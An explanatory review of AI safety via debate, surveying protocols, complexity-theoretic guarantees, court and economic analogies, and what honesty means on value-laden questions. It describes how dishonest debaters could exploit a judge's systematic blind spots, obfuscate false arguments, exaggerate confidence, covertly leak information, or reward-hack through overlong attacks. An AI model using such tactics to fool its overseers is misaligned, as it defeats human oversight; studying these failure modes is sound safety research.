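# Can Non-Expert Judges Pick the Honest Side in Debates over Value-Laden Questions?

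## How debates and trials ask a non-expert to choose between advocates

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most experiments since then have used questions with known answers, such as reading comprehension and mathematics. How well the method works is much less clear when the question depends on values or the evidence doesn't settle the facts. Courts have long faced a similar problem, because they let opposing parties hire experts who contradict each other and then ask jurors with no training in the subject to decide. Research on jurors is therefore some of the nearest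 evidence available, although trials and AI debates differ in ways that limit how far it applies.

### The supervision problem

Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, a second model is trained to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. This method depends on the raters being able to tell a good output from a bad one.

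People lose that ability gradually as tasks get harder. Irving and colleagues start with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as classifying an image. A person cannot demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, but can recognise a good one. On harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to find, even with an explanation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, but nothing in the process makes it truthful. Researchers call the task of giving accurate feedback under these conditions scalable oversight.

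In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) write that people are limited by bias and by how much they can work through in the time available, as well as by missing knowledge. One of their examples is whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions might require more kinds of expertise than any one person has.

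### The debate protocol

The 2018 proposal has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training pushes each debater to win more often.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, the debaters are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing that would change the judge's mind again, Bob wins. The judge has followed a single line of objection and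 reply, without surveying the world's destinations or fully comparing these two. The hope is that strong debaters pick the line that matters. Whether honesty then wins depends on the assumption that lies are harder to tell than to refute, which needs separate examination.

Step 5 makes this a training method. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and just answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show how a working system calculates the rewards. One copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another copy attacks the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If it votes "correct" six times, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both rewards then update the single model that plays both roles.

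In the original proposal the debaters choose their own answers, and they may choose the same one. Most experimenters assign the answers instead. Michael and colleagues gave one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that they could count how often judges found the truth. The price is that every such debate contains somebody who has to argue for a falsehood, whereas Irving and colleagues listed the absence of any forced liar among their reasons for optimism. (Their own first experiment also fixed one debater as the liar, for the same practical reason.)

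Michael and colleagues also gave the judge a more active part. The judge opened by stating a probability for each answer, commented between rounds, and chose when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ends at 80% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42. The same confidence in the wrong answer scores about −2.42. Over many debates the best policy is to report one's real degree of belief, and to stop when another round would probably teach too little to be worth the charge.

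### Simulating the gap in expertise

Testing debate requires debaters who have an advantage over the judge. In 2018 language models were too weak to reason better than the judge, so Irving and colleagues gave their debaters more information instead, a setup called information asymmetry. The debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal.

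Michael and colleagues did the same with text. Their debaters read a science fiction story averaging about 27,700 characters, while the judge read only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The stories were fictional and obscure, so judges could rarely guess the answer beforehand. In 91% of debates, they started within five percentage points of even odds.

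Hiding a text from the judge is a clean way to create a gap in knowledge, but a debater can close that gap by quoting the text, whereas a judge who cannot follow the reasoning may not recover at all. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in which the judge was a weaker model that saw everything the debaters saw. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hid nothing. They had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts and weaker models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a weak model may be so poor at following arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise, and that its shortcomings may not resemble those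 of a person facing a superhuman system.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy. A single AI system, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can question the consultant. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's allowance of words and quotations so that the judge received as much material per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which one expert of unknown reliability faces one person who cannot check its claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since the user has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

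But an ordinary chatbot is not randomly assigned to argue for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues concede in their 2024 study that this random assignment probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They added a condition in which the judge answers alone, and another, open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also drops the requirement to argue for a wrong answer. So a report that debate "beat consultancy" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of consultancy was used.

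### The same steps in a courtroom

When OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, its summary, *AI safety via debate*, compared the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Irving and colleagues thought that knowing when legal argument leads to the truth would help in designing debates.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at dusk, and the pedestrian sues the driver for negligence over a back injury. The question is whether the driver must pay. Each side argues for the answer that serves its interests, rather than one assigned at random. Each side also hires experts, perhaps an engineer who reconstructs crashes and a surgeon who reads spinal scans. The rounds consist of testimony, cross-examination by the other side's lawyer, and closing arguments. The trial judge then explains the law, and the jurors discuss the case in private and return a verdict. If the pedestrian wins, the driver or an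 insurer pays.

In a trial, an expert supplies knowledge of the subject and a lawyer builds the case, whereas an AI debater does both. According to professional guidance from the D.C. Bar, an advocate does not vouch for the evidence.

A trial puts the burden of proof on one side. In a civil case, the pedestrian must show that every element of the claim is more likely true than not, so the driver wins if the evidence balances exactly. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty may still be right to acquit. The judge in an AI debate usually has no such default and picks the likelier answer. Irving and colleagues did want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and justifies it, but an experiment with two assigned answers leaves little room for that, beyond letting the judge report a probability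 near one half.

Jurors, too, hear only what the trial judge admits. State courts have their own rules, but in federal courts the main rule for screening experts is the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The side calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The judge may consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether the field accepts it. The judge does not choose between two respectable theories. According to the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), courts should admit even conflicting opinions if each meets the standard, so jurors may hear experts who disagree. Under Rule 403, the judge may also exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

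AI debates have fewer rules than trials. Michael and colleagues verified quotations. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's arguments because in early runs the critic had written longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing more from the courts, such as having a mediator remove certain arguments before the judge sees them.

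Lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to the client. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement to the court or offering evidence that the lawyer knows to be false. A lawyer can argue a weak case within those limits, but a debater defending the wrong answer may have no honest case to make and is restrained mainly by the prospect of losing. Irving and colleagues would have the judge punish misleading behaviour once the opponent exposes it. Michael and colleagues dropped that instruction because honest debaters also make mistakes, and found that judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway.

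Jurors deliberate and hear one another's reasons before they vote. According to Carro and colleagues, however, AI debate experiments before theirs used a single judge for each debate.

Finally, debate training uses verdicts to train the advocates, which a trial does not. A lawyer may learn something from losing, but debate training roughly amounts to reshaping the debaters, over a great many verdicts, to suit the judge. If jurors make a systematic error, such as trusting the longer argument, some litigants lose their cases, but when a debate judge makes that error, the debaters can also learn to exploit it. Most experiments leave out this training. Carro and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues in 2024, prompted existing models to debate and recorded the verdicts without training anything, so in this respect their work is closer to a trial than to the 2018 proposal.

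Debate may have an advantage over adversarial trials, where critics complain that the better or richer advocate wins. Michael and colleagues note that using the same model on both sides of a debate may remove much of that imbalance.

### Three kinds of question

Some questions are checkable, meaning that someone can establish the answer without relying on the debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses detective stories to pose such questions. Two debaters accuse different suspects based on the same clues, and the story's solution shows who is guilty.

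An underdetermined question also concerns facts, but the available evidence does not settle it. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*, a 1997 US Supreme Court case, the parties disputed whether exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had promoted one man's lung cancer. Studies may show that a substance causes a disease in general without showing what caused it in a particular patient.

A value-laden question depends partly on what is good, fair or permissible. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, and must decide whether to give it to the younger one. The doctors could agree on each patient's chance of survival and still disagree about whether the younger one should get it.

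Real questions often mix all of these, as negligence cases show. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, the pedestrian has to prove that the driver was negligent, that the pedestrian suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. The car's speed may be checkable if the car recorded it. Whether the crash caused the back pain could be underdetermined, especially if the pedestrian already had a bad back. Whether the driver was negligent depends on a standard that the jury has to fill in. Under a companion instruction, reproduced in the law firm Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, jurors "must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted." Drivers must watch for pedestrians and control their speed, but the general standard contains no figure for how much to slow down at dusk,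 so two juries could accept every measurement in the case and still disagree about whether the driver slowed down enough.

Jurors using California's verdict form *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025) answer separate questions about negligence and causation. Questions to an AI system can rarely be divided so clearly. One of the sample questions in the 2018 proposal is "Should we interview Eve?", with her résumé attached, and the answer depends on both what Eve has done and what the employer ought to care about. Irving and Askell make the general point that when trainers ask people whether an output is "better or worse", the replies contain both factual judgements and value judgements.

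### Where verdicts can be scored

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. To compute it, researchers need ground truth, an answer established independently of the debate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics for this reason. They kept the reference answers out of the debaters' rewards and used them only to measure the effects of training. They also acknowledge that debate is most needed where no such answers exist, such as in "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs." *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restricts its argument for debate's safety to AI research questions that don't involve value judgements.

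Michael and colleagues found that even their reading test had some arguable questions and some wrong official answers. Judges had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so they were partly guessing what the writer thought. With a real user there is no such writer, and an ambiguous question has to be interpreted in light of that user's situation, values and goals.

The evidence on underdetermined and value-laden questions is therefore indirect. Later discoveries settle some underdetermined questions, and researchers can then score the old verdicts. Otherwise they can change one thing at a time, such as the strength of the evidence or the skill of an advocate, and check whether verdicts change when, and only when, they should. They can also extrapolate from checkable questions, but that assumes judges approach the other kinds in much the same way, which is not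 obvious. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a single quotation could easily resolve, but the story still contained the answer, and an honest debater could support it with several passages. A value-laden question, such as how careful a driver ought to be, can't be settled that way, even by quoting an engineer's report in full.

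## Why honesty is expected to win, and what that requires of the judge

The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others, but they also give a reason to expect it. If an answer is false, something in the argument for it must be false too. The debater arguing for it has to defend every step, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. When the opponent attacks a step, the defender has to support it, so the dispute moves to smaller and smaller claims until it reaches one the judge can check.

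Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph that the judge could not see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice marks a thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, partly because the facts in a photograph constrain one another and partly because a debater can end the argument by revealing a pixel, which nobody can fake. They point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

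The judge also has to follow some rules that don't come naturally. One is to accept a statement that the opponent leaves unchallenged, because a capable opponent would have attacked it if it were false. Early in training this is a poor inference, since the opponent may have missed the flaw. Another is to reject an argument once the opponent exposes one false step. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who hears an emotionally convincing point and a weaker, misleading one will still believe the first after the opponent refutes the second.

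Many real arguments also add up several pieces of weak evidence rather than forming a chain of steps, so refuting one piece leaves most of the case intact. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They concede that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### How far a limited judge can reach

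Irving and colleagues made the argument precise by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program, which is roughly what computer scientists mean by a fast one. The number of steps such a program needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

On its own, such a judge can answer only the questions it can work out quickly. If one debater offers a solution, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a school can fit its classes into a timetable without clashes. With an opponent, the judge can also decide whether there is a proposal that survives every objection, and further rounds allow replies to the objections, objections to the replies, and so on. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question,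 the judge can settle every question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, such as finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on its length.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice says there are 173. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After ten splits, a single number remains. Alice may end up claiming that 1,001 is prime, when it is 7 × 11 × 13. The judge only has to check some addition and test one number. The same debate about the numbers below 2³⁰⁰, which are far too many to examine, takes 300 splits.

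The theorem has demanding conditions. It shows that a suitable judge exists for each problem in PSPACE, but not that any particular person is one. It also assumes that the program acting as judge never gets the last check wrong and that both debaters play perfectly, so Bob already knows the correct count for every range. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also describe a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the last disputed step may still involve concepts the judge has never met. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that raw computing power is the right way to picture an AI system's advantage. They think such a system is more likely to surpass people by having learned facts about the world that people haven't.

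If the judge is reliable, though, very little checking is enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate a judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a computation of *s* steps, that takes at most

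log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. With about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads 23 bits of a record that contains over a million. They also prove that this economy is general. Any problem that debate can decide efficiently, it can decide with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. This would save a great deal of human time, but the verdict then depends entirely on the judge reading those few bits correctly.

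### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that requirement. It treats human judgement as a black box, or "oracle". The protocol can get a person's answer to a yes-or-no question, but has no information about how the person reached it.

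Suppose someone wants to know whether low-speed crashes cause lasting back pain, and a proper review of the research would take 4,000 judgement calls, such as whether a given study had a reasonable control group. Alice writes out the whole review and predicts what a person would answer at each point. Bob picks one prediction he thinks is wrong, and a person answers only that question. People answer the same number of questions however long the review is. The honest debater does only slightly more work than the review itself would take, even against an opponent with far more computing power. This kind of debate is called "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the judge and the honest debater.

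However, Alice has to write out everything in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a piece of software. The system would have to document how and why every part of the code works. Alice has much less work to do if she splits her claim into a few broad sub-claims and expands only the one that Bob attacks.

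But this shortcut has a serious weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can sometimes divide up a false claim so that nobody, including that debater, knows which part is false. Suppose Alice claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take impractically long. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these statements is false, but a random guess has only a 1% chance of finding it, and if he does, Alice can divide that range into another 100. To the judge, Bob seems to have accused Alice of lying and then failed to find the lie. The judge could run the quick test in this case,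 so the problem matters most for claims that have no such test. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments had also arisen naturally in earlier experiments.

In prover-estimator debate, their 2025 solution, Alice (the prover) still divides up the claim, but Bob (the estimator) only has to give a probability for each part. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Bob can now say that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor. This is the right probability if the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges and Bob doesn't know which. Even if the 100 statements were independent, they would all be true only about 37% of the time, so Alice has not established that the number is prime. She also can't show that any particular 99% is wrong. Bob wins if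 neither of them can locate a flaw, and he needs only modestly more computation than Alice does.

But an honest Alice can lose in the same way. If she has a correct argument with 100 necessary steps, Bob can rate each one at 99%, and she would have to show that the true figure is 100%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the parts. Without stability, the protocol is less useful because some true arguments fail, but it is no less safe, because an honest estimator can still beat false arguments on average over many questions.

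One way to make an argument stable is to support each part with many pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Both the stability and the safety guarantee then depend on the pieces being independent. Ten studies of back pain that all use one hospital's records are closer to one study than to ten. The protocol cannot detect such overlap, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, examines this gap, but by its own account nobody who works on debate protocols has checked the analysis.

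### Why a narrow majority loses

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the restriction to stable arguments but simplifies the protocol. Bob either picks a sub-claim to dispute or objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he can demonstrate that sensitivity.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice lists 66 that do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't belong on the list. If Bob picks one paper from the list at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the argument has three such levels, his chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1 in 64 (4³). He would need some hundreds of runs to be nearly certain of catching it, but checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 claims (99³).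 If Alice lists only 50 papers instead, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if her list is accurate.

In return, Li and colleagues get a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers. In their protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for each individual question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's, and honesty wins on average across questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box. To cover more kinds of question, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge.

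The evidence on an underdetermined question is often closely balanced, so the honest side may have only arguments that would collapse after one small error. Distrusting such arguments seems reasonable, particularly if every step relies on somebody's judgement, but the rule in effect puts a heavier burden of proof on Alice than a plaintiff bears in a civil court.

### A judge who is right 98% of the time

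These theorems all assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly. Suppose instead that debates on some subject can end in any of 100 final claims. The judge is right about 98 of them, but always accepts a false one that sounds like common sense and always rejects a true one that sounds absurd. A test on all 100 claims would put the judge's accuracy at 98%. A test on 20 claims chosen at random would miss both errors about 64% of the time.

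If each debate ended on a claim picked at random from the list, the dishonest side would win 2% of debates. But the debaters influence which claim a debate ends on. A dishonest Alice can design her argument so that its only false step is the claim that sounds like common sense. Bob correctly points to that step, but the judge accepts it. If an honest argument contains the true claim that sounds absurd, a dishonest Bob can attack that claim. If dishonest debaters can reach one of these two claims in 60% of debates, the honest side wins only 40%, even though the judge is 98% accurate on the full list.

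Steering won't always work. An honest Alice may be able to support her answer without the absurd-sounding truth, and Bob may be able to explain why the common-sense claim is false, though Irving and colleagues were not sure he could. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Bob's explanation may rely on premises that both AI systems accept but the judge does not.

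Random errors would do much less damage. If a judge had a 2% chance of misjudging each claim, debaters could not steer the debate toward claims the judge was more likely to get wrong. If three such judges erred independently, their majority would be wrong about a claim only about 0.1% of the time. But three judges with the same two blind spots would all make the same two errors, so adding judges helps only if their blind spots differ.

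*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) discusses judge hacking, which means exploiting a judge's errors to win. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so the judge's performance on the worst claims an adversary can reach is what matters.

Something like this happened in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. When the judge saw six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time and its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that formed part of the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't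 rule out an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

Human judges can be swayed too. In the detective-story experiment of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, devices such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only dialogues in which the device also swayed at least one AI judge. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues tried to keep debaters from citing results that don't exist by telling the judge to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it.

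Training can multiply the judge's errors. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who learn only from verdicts, not from the true answers. They show that, for any number *d*, there are problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, *k* wrong labels add about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. They also construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn, but that two debaters can learn after a few mistakes if they cooperate to get information out of the judge. These worst cases don't show how common such problems are in practice, but they are a reason not to assume that a small error rate in the judge means a small error rate in the trained system.

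### What economists assume about advocates

Long before AI debate, economists studied the similar question of when a decision-maker can rely on people who want a particular decision. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that these people can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A sophisticated decision-maker may then need only one of them. If a car seller who could prove the mileage says nothing, the buyer assumes the worst, which gives every seller with a better car a reason to disclose. But the buyer has to know what the seller could have proved and what the seller wants.

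Competition can make up for a buyer who doesn't know these things if the parties' interests are opposed enough. This requires that whenever the buyer is about to make a choice the full evidence wouldn't support, some party prefers the better-informed choice and has the evidence to bring it about. Two AI debaters are certainly opposed if each gains exactly what the other loses. The quotations that Michael and colleagues verified are close to unforgeable evidence, but a debater's unsupported claim that experts agree is not.

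In *Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian* (1996), Froeb and Kobayashi find that a jury that mistakes selected evidence for a random sample can still reach the right decision, even with a biased prior belief, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. For example, suppose the jury is trying to estimate the probability *p* that a coin lands heads. The plaintiff pays for flips and shows the jury only the heads, while the defendant pays for flips and shows only the tails. If each flip costs *c*, a head costs the plaintiff *c*/*p* on average and a tail costs the defendant *c*/(1 − *p*), so evidence is cheaper for the side that the truth favours. If the award is proportional to the jury's estimate and both sides have the same stakes and cost per flip, each side keeps flipping until more evidence isn't worth the money. Heads then make up a share *p* of what the jury sees, so the jury can get the right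 answer by simply counting. But if the plaintiff's flips cost half as much as the defendant's, a fair coin will seem to land heads two-thirds of the time.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) study why anyone would look for evidence. They assume that an employer cannot observe how hard an investigator works and can pay only according to the final decision. An investigator who has found evidence for one side then has little reason to look for evidence on the other, because the two findings might cancel out and leave the decision where it started. Hiring two advocates, and rewarding each when the decision favors their side, gives both a reason to search. An advocate may also hide unhelpful evidence, so the opponent needs to be able to find it.

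All of these models assume that the decision-maker can understand the evidence once someone produces it. Even jurors who are naive about why they are seeing so many heads can always tell heads from tails.

### When the last claim is a value judgement

In the case of the single ventilator, Alice argues that the younger patient should have it. Bob first disputes her estimate of that patient's chance of survival, which the judge can check against the hospital's records. Bob then accepts the estimate but denies that having more years ahead should count for more than having arrived first. Alice can break her claim into smaller ones, and Bob can attack one of those, but they may well end up with another claim about what matters. With no fact to check, the judge can only decide whether that claim seems right.

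The theorems still apply in a sense, because they treat human judgement as a black box and define the correct answer as whatever follows from the answers it gives. If their other conditions hold, debate would faithfully extend the judge's opinions on small moral claims to a large one, including any prejudice in those opinions. It is also unclear how to measure the judge's reliability. In the example of the 100 claims, somebody knew which two the judge had got wrong, but people who disagree about the ventilator may also disagree about which small claims the judge got wrong.

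Irving and colleagues recognised that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They were particularly unsure whether argument would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested choosing a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased, and testing whether longer debates change the amount of bias. This test requires an independent way to recognise bias. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their experiment for a similar reason. They could have measured whether debate changed judges' opinions, but a change would not necessarily have meant better judgement.

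## What the honest side is when facts or values do not settle the question

So far, the honest side has been the debater defending the correct answer, a definition experimenters can use when they know that answer. When they don't, "honest" could mean at least four things, and a debate that rewards one kind of honesty may not reward the others.

### Four meanings of honesty

Suppose a city council asks whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Alice argues for the change and Bob against it, and a local resident judges. Of eleven small, equally strong studies of similar changes, six suggest that serious injuries fall and five suggest that they don't. Both debaters therefore think the change is slightly more likely than not to prevent injuries, and that it is worth making on balance. In fact, drivers in this city would ignore the new signs, so the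 change would achieve almost nothing.

If honesty means correctness, Bob is probably the honest side. Buhl and colleagues define honesty this way in their safety case, as outputting correct answers. Under this definition, it doesn't matter that Bob is right by luck.

Sincerity means defending what one believes, which is closer to the everyday meaning of honesty. Bob is insincere, because he thinks the council should make the change. Alice is sincere as long as she doesn't claim to be certain. In the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters could have argued for the change, but an experimenter who assigns the answers rules that out. It is unclear how far sincerity applies to an AI system. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Still, sincerity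 is a weaker requirement than correctness, because nobody can be blamed for an error that nobody could have found. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body where Buhl and colleagues worked on the safety case, also published it as a forum post, which suggests that a protocol designed for honesty instead of correctness might not need the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate requires.

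Candour means presenting the evidence without misleading. If Alice describes the six favourable studies and never mentions the other five, she may say only true things, but she has not been candid. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee candour either. A debater can usually win in several ways, and can choose among them for some other purpose. For example, Alice might pick the studies that also make the mayor look incompetent.

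Holland and colleagues work this out for a form of doubly efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. Alice can shift her reports slightly up or down without losing. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information she conveys about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent look for discrepancies that persist across several rounds, which requires extra work from the judge. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their scheme, where a debate about whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

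Under the last meaning, reflective endorsement, the honest side defends what the judge would endorse on reflection. Irving and Askell imagine a person who has all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think, and who has learned to avoid their own biases. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. This person would almost always answer a purely factual question correctly, so endorsement and correctness hardly differ there, but they can differ on questions of value. The resident, on learning that drivers would ignore the signs, might still want the lower limit because a city ought to declare that children matter more than through traffic. Alice would then be defending what the judge endorses, even if Bob is correct. But calling Bob correct assumes that the resident can be wrong about what a city ought to declare, even after unlimited reflection.

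### When the evidence barely favours one answer

Now suppose the council asks only the factual question of whether the lower limit would reduce serious injuries. The strength of evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Suppose each favourable study has a ratio of 1.2 and each unfavourable one a ratio of 1/1.2. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply, so five of each cancel out and one favourable study is left over. A judge who starts at even odds ends at odds of 1.2 to 1, and

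1.2 / (1 + 1.2) ≈ 0.55.

A sincere and candid debater would therefore say that the change is slightly more likely than not to reduce injuries. A judge who weighs the evidence perfectly would answer yes and would be right on about 55% of questions like this one, so low accuracy here does not imply bad judging. Researchers would need about 950 such debates to have an 80% chance of statistically distinguishing this judge from someone tossing a coin.

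Debaters who are competing to win have no reason to state a moderate probability such as 55%. Suppose, as a crude model, that the judge averages the debaters' stated probabilities. If Alice says 55% and Bob says 10%, the average is about 33% and Bob wins. Alice does better to say 90%, which raises the average to 50%. Real judges are less gullible, but any judge who gives some weight to a debater's confidence creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

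The debater with the weaker case also has a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. If the judge always picks the more likely answer, presenting the eleven studies fairly guarantees that Bob loses. A misleading claim that works one time in five gives him a 20% chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest the judge could award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or a loss, so that a gamble that makes Bob's position worse on average would lower his expected score. But Alice would still gain by moving the judge from 55% to 70%.

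Judges can have better incentives than debaters, as under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used. But that rule was designed for questions that a debate can largely resolve. Moving from 50% to a justified 55% raises a judge's expected score by only about 0.006, while each extra round lowers it by 0.05, so a judge who expected evidence this weak would do best not to ask for it.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a contest that rewards moderate answers. The debaters can reveal evidence but cannot falsify it, and the judge updates correctly on each piece. The logarithms of the likelihood ratios add up, so each debater presents the strongest evidence for their own side. If Alice presents six studies and Bob presents his five, the judge ends with 55% confidence in Alice's answer. If Bob presents nothing, the judge ends at 75%. If the rules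 allow each side only five studies, the judge ends at 50%, an error that arises because the limit excludes Alice's sixth study.

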